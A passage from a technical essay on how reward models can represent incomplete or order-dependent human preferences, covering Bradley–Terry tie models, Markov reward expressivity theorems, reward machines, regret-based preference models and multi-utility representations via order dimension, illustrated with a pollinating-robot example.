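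They conclude that current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". The theorem does not support so broad a conclusion, because it covers a robot that decides whether to defer and treats its estimate as certain, whereas a chatbot's reward model only scores responses. In their simulations, robots with a single best estimate never deferred, but the people had one noisy utility, so the simulations did not test incomparability. Their argument about the data is more secure. A learner that assumes the same amount of noise on every pair can't distinguish a person's mistakes from her conflicts.

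### Recording a tie

Recording a tie spares the annotator an arbitrary choice, but under the 2017 coding it leads to the same scores. The coding gives each option a target of one half, so if d is the difference between their scores, the loss is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d). This equals the average loss when annotators choose by flipping a fair coin. So if everyone marks A+ against B and A against B as ties, the fitted scores for A+, B and A are again 0.58, 0 and −0.58, and the optimal policy again favors A+ over B by about 300 to 1.

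A tie label has practical advantages. One tie gives as much information as a large number of coin flips, without the random variation. It also keeps habit out of the data when an annotator would otherwise pick the same side every time. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they are not too common. However, those ties came from a simulated annotator that reported a tie when two Atari clips earned the same reward, so they reflected real indifference.

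*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) codes "no preference" in the same way, but tries to reduce the mismatch by changing people's answers. In a game where a vehicle collects coins and drives to a goal, participants learned to compare routes by a given formula, such as the total reward along the route, and their answers then followed it closely. In a follow-up that asked people to apply their training in a new setting, the answers did not conform to one of the formulas, possibly because the task was tiring. Such training could make incomparable pairs disappear from a dataset by teaching people to apply a formula, even though they might still be unable to rank the pairs by their own standards.

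### Discarding the pair

Discarding an unrankable pair adds no false comparison, but it can leave the scores undetermined. Let a1 and a2 be runs with ten and nine tulips and nothing else. Let b1 and b2 be runs that meet p2, in which the robot pollinates five and four daisies before the tulips. Suppose that Bob prefers a1 to a2 and b1 to b2 but can't rank either tulip run against either mixed run. Discarding the four cross pairs leaves the loss

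−log σ(r(a1) − r(a2)) − log σ(r(b1) − r(b2)).

Adding a number c to the scores of both a1 and a2 doesn't change the loss, because c cancels in the first term and doesn't appear in the second. The data therefore fit equally well whether the tulip runs both score above the mixed runs, both score below them, or fall in between. But the policy depends on c. With β = 0.1, raising the scores of both tulip runs by half a point multiplies the odds of a1 against b1 by e^5, or about 148.

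A neural network will still give each run a definite score, because the same weights compute all of them. The two groups' relative scores will then depend on the network's initial weights, any penalty for large weights, and how much the runs resemble other outputs in the data, because none of Bob's comparisons settles how the groups rank against each other.

This happens only if no series of ranked pairs connects the two groups. In the original garden, Bob prefers p1 to both p2 and p3, so p2 and p3 stay connected through p1 even when the program discards the comparison between them. Their order then depends on how reliably annotators choose p1 over each of them. Suppose they choose it over p2 95% of the time and over p3 90% of the time. Leaving p4 aside, the fitted reward for p3 is about 0.75 higher than for p2, which predicts that people would choose p3 over p2 68% of the time, although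 nobody ranked the two.

Christiano and colleagues' method of selecting questions might keep returning to pairs that people can't rank. They trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. If the data don't determine how the rewards of two groups of clips compare, the predictions may well differ on pairs with one clip from each group, so the program would select those pairs. If people can't compare the clips, the program discards their answers and the predictions still differ.

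### Models with a tie outcome

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model decades ago to predict ties as a separate outcome. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, requires a winner to lead by a margin m:

P(x chosen over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y) − m).

The probability that y wins has the same form with x and y swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. In Davidson's 1970 version, the probabilities of the three outcomes are proportional to e^(r(x)) for x, e^(r(y)) for y, and ν·e^((r(x)+r(y))/2) for a tie, where ν sets how common ties are.

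With m = 1.1 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 2 in Davidson's, both predict a tie half the time when the scores are equal. If x leads by 2.2 points, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 75% wins for x, 21% ties and 4% losses, while Davidson's predicts 56%, 38% and 6%. In both, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the scores and shrinks as the gap grows. So if we record "I can't compare these" as a tie, the model has to give similar scores to any two options that people often say they can't compare.

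Without noise, Rao and Kupper's model becomes the threshold rule from the previous section, with m as its margin. That rule handles A+, A and B. Benavoli and colleagues also describe such a rule, but for people who can't perceive small differences. They treat a conflict between several utilities as a separate case.

The four runs above show why the two cases differ. Suppose that scores and a margin m did reproduce Bob's preferences. Then r(a1) − r(a2) > m and r(b1) − r(b2) > m. Adding these inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

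(r(a1) − r(b2)) + (r(b1) − r(a2)) > 2m.

At least one of the two brackets must be greater than m. So for any choice of scores and margin, the rule ranks a1 above b2 or b1 above a2, even though Bob can't rank either pair.

Giving each outcome's score its own margin of error can't represent these preferences either, however wide the margins are. Suppose a reward model reported a range for every run, and one run counted as better exactly when its whole range lay above the other's. The bottom of a1's range would be above the top of a2's, which must be at least as high as the bottom of b1's, or b1 would count as better than a2. The bottom of b1's range would be above the top of b2's, which must be at least as high as the bottom of a1's, or a1 would count as better than b2. The bottom of a1's range would then have to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

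Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that a finite set of strict preferences can be represented by scores, with one outcome preferred to another exactly when its score is higher by more than a fixed margin, unless the set contains one of two patterns. The first is two chains of two ranked outcomes each, where neither outcome in one chain is comparable with either outcome in the other. The second is a chain of three ranked outcomes that are all incomparable with a fourth, as when a person prefers more tulips to fewer but cannot rank nine, ten or eleven tulips against another outcome, B. Both patterns arise easily when a person can rank outcomes within each kind but not across kinds.

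### Partial orders as training data

Some methods accept partial orders from people as data, but this is different from learning an incomplete preference. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which combines pairwise preferences with examples of good and bad behavior. It treats each piece of feedback as a strict partial order over stretches of behavior. For instance, a good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far, and a bad one ranks below all of that behavior.

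LEOPARD learns a single reward function from these orders. For each item in an order, it models the person as choosing that item from a set that contains it and everything ranked below it. With the weight on the feedback set to 1, the probability of choosing item x is

e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + the sum of e^(r(y)) over every y ranked below x).

Training adjusts the scores to make these choices likely. Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward never contradicts the feedback. This is the one-way property from the previous section.

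Bob's preferences over the four goals form a partial order, so LEOPARD could train on them unchanged. Scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0 for p1 through p4 give a loss of 0.29, not counting an extra term that keeps the reward smooth. This is well below 0.69, so the scores violate none of Bob's preferences. Scores of 6, 2, 4 and 0 give the same loss but reverse the order of p2 and p3. Training could produce either set of scores, and both rank p2 and p3, which Bob left unranked.

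The format also doesn't distinguish a pair that Bob can't compare from one that nobody asked him about. In both cases the order contains no relation between the pair's two members, and the loss has no term that compares them directly. So if Bob answered "I can't compare these", it would have the same effect as discarding the pair.

Brown and colleagues found that LEOPARD outperformed existing ways of combining preferences with demonstrations when feedback was limited. They simulated the feedback using a known reward function for each task. That function gives every trajectory a number, so the experiments contained no incomparable outcomes.

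## What does the order of events add to the problem?

Rewards added up step by step can't express some preferences about order, even if the person can rank every outcome. To separate this limit from incomparability, suppose again that Bob prefers p2 (two types of flower, starting with daisies or orchids) to p3 (only tulips), so that scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for p1 through p4 represent his ranking.

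### Where sums fail

If the robot earns a fixed reward for each type of flower, r(t) for tulips and r(d) for daisies, then "tulips, daisies" and "daisies, tulips" earn the same total, though Bob wants the tulips first.

Discounting can break this tie. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, a number below 1. The total for "tulips, daisies" is then higher than the total for "daisies, tulips" by (1 − γ)(r(t) − r(d)), which is positive if tulips have a higher reward than daisies. More generally, the reward can depend on the step, with r1(x) for the first flower and r2(y) for the second.

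Rewards that vary by step still fail for Bob's neighbor, who wants the robot to end with the type it began with. She prefers "tulips, tulips" to "tulips, daisies", and "daisies, daisies" to "daisies, tulips". Her two preferences require

r1(t) + r2(t) > r1(t) + r2(d), so r2(t) > r2(d);

r1(d) + r2(d) > r1(d) + r2(t), so r2(d) > r2(t).

No sum r1(x) + r2(y), where x is the first event and y is the second, can represent both x1y1 ≻ x1y2 and x2y2 ≻ x2y1. The first preference requires r2(y1) > r2(y2), and the second requires r2(y2) > r2(y1). The sum fails because which second event is better depends on the first event, but r2 depends only on the second.

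Bob's ranking contains the same pattern. After tulips he prefers daisies to more tulips (p1 over p3), and after daisies he prefers tulips to more daisies (p2 over p4). He already had both preferences before he ranked p2 against p3. So his original preorder rules out summed rewards for two independent reasons, the incomparability of p2 and p3 and this pattern. Ranking p2 against p3 removes the incomparability but leaves the pattern.

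### Adding memory

The proof assumes that the reward for the second flower can't depend on the first. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, so we can remove that restriction by recording the relevant history in the state. We can also remove it by scoring the whole trajectory at the end.

A score for whole trajectories can always be converted into rewards for single steps if those rewards may depend on the history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for an event e after a history h as the change in utility that it causes:

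r(e; h) = u(h followed by e) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole trajectory. With Bob's scores, the reward is 1 for tulips as the first flower and then 2 for daisies, for a total of 3. In the opposite order, the reward is 0 for daisies and then 2 for tulips, for a total of 2.

In general, this reward requires a complete memory of the past, which Bowling and colleagues note may be beyond a bounded agent. But for Bob's goals, the robot only has to track which of six situations it is in.

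| Pollinated so far | Reward if tulips come next | Reward if daisies come next | Reward if orchids come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only tulips | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only daisies | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only orchids | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tulips first, then another type | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two types, starting with daisies or orchids | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, the rewards in each run add up to Bob's score for that run. The table describes a reward machine. Subramani, Williams and colleagues define this in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* as a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. Six memory states are enough for runs of any length, although there are 3^10 = 59,049 different sequences of just ten pollinations.

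One number per run is therefore enough to capture the order of events, but it cannot represent incomparability, even with memory. If Bob again found p2 and p3 incomparable, the totals in the table would still put p2 above p3. A preference automaton keeps this kind of memory but gives its states partly ordered ranks instead of numbers.

### What the theorems establish

The garden is one case of a general result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task in finite environments: a set of acceptable policies, an order over policies, and an order over trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

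One of their examples has two states, with two actions in each. Three of the four policies are acceptable, and the unacceptable one takes the second action in both states. Any Markov reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. If the acceptable policies only have to score higher than the unacceptable one, giving the second action less reward in each state is enough.

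Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. Such a test is possible for trajectories because a trajectory's total reward is a linear function of the step rewards. Each preference therefore becomes a linear inequality, and a suitable reward exists only if all the inequalities can hold together. The neighbor's two inequalities cannot both hold, so no Markov reward fits those preferences.

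Abel and colleagues describe their tasks as partial orders, but their proof only requires a reward to reproduce the comparisons in the order. The reward may rank the remaining pairs in any way. The failures therefore come from comparisons the person does make, not from incomparability.

Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They were examining Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They consider preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the expected value of some utility function over whole histories represents them. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity, applied here to distributions. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third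 option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity requires that when B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, turns this utility into a sum of Markov rewards. In terms of utility, it requires that adding the same event e to the start of two histories A and B multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(e) between 0 and 1:

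u(e followed by A) − u(e followed by B) = γ(e) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may depend on the event, can represent preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Bob violates the fifth axiom if an event records only the type of flower. He prefers a run with only tulips to a run with only daisies. If we add tulips to the start of both, he prefers "tulips, daisies" to "tulips, tulips". This reverses his preference, so γ would have to be negative, which the axiom doesn't allow. His inability to compare p2 with p3 violated the completeness axiom instead. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals that contain incomparable outcomes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem with the same five axioms.

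Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways to specify an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and linear temporal logic, the notation in which Bob's goals are written. They asked which rankings of policies each could express, counting only policies that choose actions from the current state alone. None of the 17 was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. For example, a single temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so the formula for p1 can separate the best runs from all others but can't rank p2, p3 and p4.

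Scores for whole trajectories also cannot express some goals that involve chance. Suppose someone wants a certain trajectory to occur with at least 50% probability and doesn't care how far above 50% the probability goes. Subramani and colleagues prove that no trajectory score expresses this goal. To favor the trajectory, the score must be higher for it than for the alternatives, which gives a 90% chance of it a higher expected score than a 60% chance. The goal violates the independence axiom, so defenders of expected utility may consider it unreasonable.

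All 17 specifications produce complete preorders over policies. Some of them use several rewards, but they then rank every possible combination of reward totals, so the additional rewards don't allow any two policies to be incomparable.

### Learning trajectory scores from comparisons

A program has to learn Bob's scores from comparisons, without being told which parts of the history matter. *Preference Transformer* (2023) does this with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The Bradley–Terry formula stays, but the score for a segment of behavior becomes a weighted sum. *PEARL* (2023), a paper about transferring preferences between robot tasks, writes the model out in a form equivalent to

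P(x chosen over y) = σ( Σ w_t(x) r_t(x) − Σ w_t(y) r_t(y) ).

The reward r_t(x) depends on everything in segment x up to step t, so tulips can have one reward at the start and another after daisies. The weight w_t(x) measures how much step t matters, and it depends on the whole segment. The network computes the weights by attention, a calculation that relates each step to the others.

*Preference Transformer* reports that agents trained on rewards learned from human comparisons solved complex navigation, locomotion and robot-manipulation tasks. This shows that the method is practical, but it is weaker evidence that the method recovers preferences about order, because a task such as reaching a place in a maze already has a simple Markov reward.

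*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) treats reward modelling as multiple-instance learning, in which a program receives a label for a collection of items and has to infer what each item contributed. The collection is a trajectory, and the items are its steps.

One advantage of a learned reward machine is that people could read its memory states, as in the table for Bob's garden. But the program would have to discover how many states the machine needs and which events move it between them. Subramani and colleagues describe efforts to learn reward machines and temporal-logic objectives as preliminary.

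### Judging an unfinished segment

Annotators often compare short segments instead of complete runs, which raises the question of whether they judge a segment by what happened in it or by where it is leading. The usual assumption is that they judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results,

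regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward that an agent could still earn from a given state.

Suppose a vehicle loses one point per move until it reaches its goal. Two moves toward the goal and two moves away both have a partial return of −2. The moves toward the goal have a regret of 0, but the moves away have a regret of 4, because the vehicle wasted two moves and needs two more to return. Partial return therefore predicts that people will be indifferent, while regret predicts that they will prefer the moves toward the goal.

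Knox and colleagues tested the regret and partial return accounts with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. They analysed 1,812 preferences from 50 people and measured how well each account predicted preferences it hadn't been fitted to. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random. With small training sets, rewards learned under the regret account produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned under partial return, but with large training sets both always did.

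Partial return also has a problem that more data can't fix. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the difference between two segments of equal length, so we can't infer the constant from the comparisons. But the constant matters in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. Changing the reward per move from −1 to +1 would make the vehicle avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not.

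The regret account doesn't solve Bob's problem. When two complete runs have the same start and predictable results, regret makes the same predictions as partial return, so it can't distinguish "tulips, daisies" from "daisies, tulips" if their rewards have equal sums. The experiment didn't test whether people's own preferences fit a Markov reward, because participants first learned the game's reward values in dollars. Participants could answer "can't tell", but Knox and colleagues excluded those answers, and regret ranks every pair of segments.

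How people judge segments also depends on the interface. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed one group each segment's partial return and another group each segment's regret, without telling either group to use the numbers. Each group's answers matched the measure it saw more closely than a control group's did. So the advantage of regret in the delivery game may partly reflect how the experimenters asked the question.

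*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people judge by regret, the usual training method learns an approximation of the optimal advantage rather than the reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. If the program learns this function exactly, using it as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This may explain why the usual method works well even though it describes people's judgments poorly. Errors in the learned function can change which policies are optimal, particularly in tasks that can end at different times.

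### The nearest sum of rewards

Markov rewards are much easier to optimise than scores for whole trajectories, so it may be worth accepting some error to use them. Drago and colleagues search for a utility u that respects a complete ranking and a Markov reward r that comes as close to it as possible. Their quadratic programme minimises

‖u − Br‖²,

the sum of squared differences between each trajectory's utility and its total reward. The matrix B lists which step rewards each trajectory collects. The best trajectory must have utility 1, the worst must have utility 0, and neighboring trajectories in the ranking must differ by at least a chosen gap ε.

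Suppose Bob's neighbor ranks the four two-flower runs in the order shown below, and set ε = 0.1. For any utility, the best-fitting sum misses each of the four scores by a quarter of

u(tulips, tulips) + u(daisies, daisies) − u(tulips, daisies) − u(daisies, tulips).

This quantity is at least 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so each score is off by at least 0.275 and the smallest possible total error, η*, is 4 × 0.275² ≈ 0.30. Many utilities reach this minimum, including the two below.

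| Run, best to worst | Utility A | Nearest sum to A | Utility B | Nearest sum to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulips, tulips | 1.0 | 0.725 | 1.0 | 0.725 |
| daisies, daisies | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| tulips, daisies | 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| daisies, tulips | 0.0 | 0.275 | 0.0 | 0.275 |

With utility A, a robot that maximises the approximate reward still chooses the neighbor's favorite run. With utility B, it chooses her third favorite and loses 0.5 in utility. The programme could return either solution, because their errors are equal.

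Drago and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can't exceed 2√η*. No trajectory's score is off by more than √η*, so neither is any policy's expected score. The best policy under the reward therefore falls short of the best policy under u by at most twice that amount. For the neighbor, the bound is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, which is uninformative because utilities run only from 0 to 1. The bound is informative when η* is below 0.25. For a preorder that needs m scores, the programme fits all of them together and the bound is 2√(mη*).

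The formula that Drago and colleagues give for r uses the inverse of BᵀB, which doesn't exist when trajectories have two or more steps. Adding 1 to every first-step reward and subtracting 1 from every second-step reward leaves all the totals unchanged, so the best r isn't unique. Replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse is a small correction that gives one of the solutions without changing the fitted totals.

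The programme's size is a bigger obstacle. It is convex, so standard software can solve it, but it has a variable for every trajectory. A robot that chooses among three types of flower 20 times has about 3.5 billion possible trajectories.

### Where language models meet the limit

The standard reward model for a language model scores the finished response as a whole, so it can rank a proof that states its assumptions first above one that has the same sentences but states them last. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models concerns such single-step decisions, where partial return and regret differ little. As far as they know, training on preferences over multi-turn conversations is not yet widespread.

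The limit returns when an agent collects rewards during a long task, and it depends on what the reward model reads at each step. Suppose a coding agent has to ask permission before it deletes a file. "Ask, delete" and "delete, ask" contain the same two actions, so a reward model that reads only the current action gives them equal totals. A model that reads the whole transcript can reward only a deletion that follows a request. But if shortening a long transcript to fit the model's input removes the request, the reward for the deletion can no longer depend on it.

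Scoring the whole task once at the end also avoids the limit, but the agent then gets a single number for what may be hundreds of actions, with no indication of which ones raised or lowered it.

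## Can several scores represent the preorder?

Several scores together can represent any preorder exactly, provided that one outcome counts as at least as good as another only when every one of its scores is at least as high. Economists call such a set of scores a multi-utility representation. For scores u1, u2 and so on, the rule is

x ≽ y exactly when ui(x) ≥ ui(y) for every i.

If x is higher on one score and y is higher on another, neither is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable. Two scores are enough to represent Bob's original preferences over the garden.

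| Goal | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| p1: tulips first, then another type | 3 | 3 |
| p2: two types, starting with daisies or orchids | 2 | 1 |
| p3: only tulips | 1 | 2 |
| p4: nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids | 0 | 0 |

Goal p1 has the highest value on both scores and p4 has the lowest. Goal p2 scores higher than p3 on u1 but lower on u2, so the pair stays unranked. Each score gives a linear extension of Bob's order. u1 gives the ranking of the gardener who puts coverage first, and u2 gives that of the gardener who puts tulips first. Bob ranks two runs only when both gardeners would agree on their order. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets incomplete preferences the same way, as the unanimous judgments of several complete preferences.

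Two scores also handle the case that the margin rules could not, where Bob can rank tulip runs against each other and mixed runs against each other but can't rank a tulip run against a mixed one. We can give a run with only n tulips the scores (0, n), and a run with n daisies before the tulips the scores (n, 0). Ten tulips then rank above nine, five daisies rank above four, and no tulip run is comparable with a mixed one.

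Every preorder has a representation of this kind if we allow enough scores. For each outcome z, define a score that is 1 for outcomes at least as good as z and 0 for the rest. If x ≽ y, then x is at least as good as every z that y is at least as good as, so none of x's scores is lower than y's. Conversely, suppose none of x's scores is lower than y's. The score for z = y is 1 for y, so it must also be 1 for x, which means that x ≽ y. In the garden, each outcome has four scores: (1, 1, 1, 1) for p1, (0, 1, 0, 1) for p2, (0, 0, 1, 1) for p3 and (0, 0, 0, 1) for p4. Adding up each outcome's scores gives 4, 2, 2 and 1, the counting score from earlier, which ties p2 with p3 even though they are incomparable.

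This construction needs as many scores as there are outcomes, and its scores jump between 0 and 1. Economists have therefore looked for scores without these problems. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, found continuous scores, which change only a little when the outcome changes a little, for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok extended the theory in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (2011), which covers finite and unrestricted sets of scores.

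Under this rule, no set of scores can represent preferences that run in a circle, because if x is at least as good as y on every score and y is at least as good as z on every score, the same holds for x and z. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) discusses a more general representation that also drops transitivity, but it requires a set of sets of functions and therefore much more information.

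### Scores for uncertain outcomes

Rain or a bird may stop Bob's robot, so it often has to choose between plans with uncertain outcomes. The scores in the table reproduce his preferences over the four goals, but so would many others, and different scores can rank uncertain plans differently. Suppose one plan leads to p1 or p4 with equal probability and another leads to p2 for certain. The risky plan has expected scores of (1.5, 1.5) and the safe plan has (2, 1), so the two are incomparable. If we raise p1's scores from (3, 3) to (9, 9), the order of the four goals stays the same, but the risky plan's expected scores become (4.5, 4.5) and it beats the safe one.

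Bob's preferences over lotteries can determine which scores are right, even though his preferences over sure outcomes can't. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, obtained a one-way utility for lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, obtained an exact representation. They assume the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, and that the set of prizes is a compact metric space, which covers any finite set. Under these assumptions, there is a set of utilities such that a person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every utility in the set. They also prove that this set is unique, roughly in the sense that two sets representing the same preferences differ only in ways that never affect a comparison, such as the scale of each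 utility.

Individual utilities in the set may ignore some strict preferences. In the example with (0, n) and (n, 0), the score that counts daisies gives nine tulips and ten tulips the same value, though Bob prefers ten. A robot that maximised only this score might settle for nine. Evren (2012) points out that the theorem of Dubra and colleagues typically produces some functions with this defect. Evren also characterises the preferences for which a compact set of utilities can avoid it.

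*Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) gives a simple repair for outcomes without chance. It adds to each score a small multiple of some function that is higher for the preferred outcome in every strict preference. The sum of Bob's two scores is such a function. If we add a tenth of it to each, ten tulips score (1, 11) and nine score (0.9, 9.9), while five daisies score (5.5, 0.5) and four score (4.4, 0.4). Ten tulips are now higher than nine on both scores, and the tulip runs remain incomparable with the mixed ones.

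### How many scores does it take?

Dushnik and Miller introduced the order dimension of a partial order in 1941. It is the smallest number of linear extensions for which x is at least as good as y exactly when every extension puts x at or above y. For a preorder with ties, we first group equally good outcomes together. The preorder in the garden example has dimension 2.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, prove that the order dimension is also the least number of scores that can represent the preorder. Numbering the outcomes in each linear extension from worst to best turns it into a score, so that many scores are enough. Conversely, if m scores represent the preorder, we can turn each one into a linear extension by breaking its ties with the remaining scores. These m linear extensions determine the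 same order, so m can't be smaller than the dimension.

A preorder with many incomparable pairs may need only a few scores. Ten mutually incomparable outcomes have over three million possible rankings, but two scores are enough to represent them. The first score numbers the outcomes from 1 to 10 in any order, and the second numbers them from 10 to 1 in the same order. For any two outcomes, the one with the higher first score has the lower second score, so neither ranks above the other.

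Other preferences need more. Consider a gardener who prefers one run to another if the robot pollinates every type of flower that it does in the other, plus at least one more, and who can't compare runs with different types otherwise. She can't rank "only tulips" against "daisies and orchids", so some score must put only tulips ahead. Similarly, some score must put only daisies ahead of tulips and orchids, and some score must put only orchids ahead of tulips and daisies. One score can't do two of these jobs. If u did the jobs for tulips and daisies, we would have

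u(tulips) > u(daisies, orchids) ≥ u(daisies) > u(tulips, orchids) ≥ u(tulips),

which is impossible. She therefore needs three scores, and three are enough, since each can record whether the robot pollinated one type. By the same argument, a garden with n types needs n scores.

Finding the smallest number of scores is computationally hard in general. Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether an order has dimension 3 or less is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Drago and colleagues conclude that constructing a smallest set of scores is NP-hard. Unless NP = ZPP, which few expect, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a number within a factor of |T|^(1−ε) of the minimum, where |T| is the number of trajectories and ε is any positive constant. With a million trajectories and ε = 0.1, this factor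 is about 250,000.

These are worst-case results about finding the fewest scores. A program that accepts more scores than necessary can construct them quickly.

### Building scores from chains

The 2025 paper by Drago and colleagues includes a polynomial-time method that takes a known partial order and covers it with chains, which are sets of trajectories that the person can fully rank. The smallest number of chains needed equals the order's width, which is the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable trajectories. A standard algorithm finds a cover with that many chains.

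The method then extends each chain to a ranking of all the trajectories. When a trajectory in the chain is incomparable with one outside it, the ranking puts the one in the chain higher. Finally, the method numbers the trajectories in each ranking from worst to best, which gives one score per chain.

Drago and colleagues illustrate this with seven trajectories, t1 to t7. The order has three ascending paths, t1–t2–t6, t1–t4–t5–t6 and t3–t7–t5–t6, and two trajectories are comparable only if they lie on the same path. No two of t2, t4 and t7 are comparable, so the width is 3. The three chains are t1–t2–t6, t3–t7–t5 and t4 alone.

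| Trajectory | Score from chain t1–t2–t6 | Score from chain t3–t7–t5 | Score from chain t4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| t2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| t3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| t4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| t5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| t6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| t7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

For example, the person can't compare t2 with t7. The ranking built from t2's chain puts t2 above t7, by 6 to 2, and the ranking built from t7's chain puts t7 above t2, by 5 to 2. The rankings disagree like this about every incomparable pair, because two incomparable trajectories can't belong to the same chain, and each is placed above the other in the ranking built from its own chain.

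In this example, the method uses one more score than it needs. The scores from t1–t2–t6 and t3–t7–t5 reproduce the whole order, so the order's dimension is 2. For ten mutually incomparable outcomes, the method produces ten scores, although two suffice.

The running time grows with |T|(|T| + w²), where w is the width. This is fast for a few thousand trajectories, but for the 3.5 billion trajectories of a robot that makes 20 choices, |T|² alone is about 10^19. The method also requires knowing how the person compares every pair of trajectories. Drago and colleagues leave the problem of learning the order from a sample of answers to later work.

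### Learning from four answers

Drago and colleagues (2026) studied that problem, which they call comparison-based reinforcement learning. An expert sees two trajectories, x and y, and gives one of four answers: x is better, y is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues assume that the expert has d hidden scores for each trajectory and that her answer depends, with some randomness, on the difference between x and y on each score. Let δ be the list of these differences. With two scores, δ = (3, −3) means that x leads by 3 on the first and trails by 3 on the second.

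Any reasonable model should predict the right answer in extreme cases, and Drago and colleagues state four requirements:

- If x's lead grows without limit by the same amount on every score, "x is better" becomes the most probable answer.
- If y's lead grows in this way, "y is better" becomes the most probable.
- If all the differences shrink to zero, "equally good" becomes the most probable.
- If x's lead grows without limit on some scores and y's grows equally on the rest, "incomparable" becomes the most probable.

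They prove that no model with two or more scores can meet these requirements and also have a convex loss. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score difference.

The proof follows the predictions along a line on which y falls as x rises, from (−∞, ∞) through (0, 0) to (∞, −∞). "Incomparable" must be the most probable of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is more than a quarter. Its loss, minus the logarithm of that probability, therefore approaches a finite value at each end. A convex function that approaches finite values at both ends of a line must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability everywhere on the line, including at (0, 0).

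In the middle of the line, "equally good" must be more probable than "incomparable", so "incomparable" has a probability of less than a half. Its probability is constant, so this limit also holds at the ends. There, "equally good" must be less probable than "incomparable", and convexity then forces its probability to zero. The two strict answers therefore have more than half the probability between them, and each has less than "incomparable", so neither can be zero. Their losses also level off at both ends, so their probabilities are constant along the line. Since the other three probabilities are constant, the probability of "equally good" must be constant too. It is then zero in the middle, where "equally good" should be the most probable answer. This is a contradiction, so no such model exists.

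Losing convexity matters most for models whose scores are weighted sums of features, because the standard Bradley–Terry loss is convex for these models, so any local minimum is also a global one. For neural networks, the standard loss is already nonconvex in the weights, and people train them anyway.

### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

Drago and colleagues propose a model that gives each answer a strength and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that strength.

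| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| x is better | (δ1 + … + δd) / 2 |
| y is better | −(δ1 + … + δd) / 2 |
| equally good | α |
| incomparable | γD(δ) + β |

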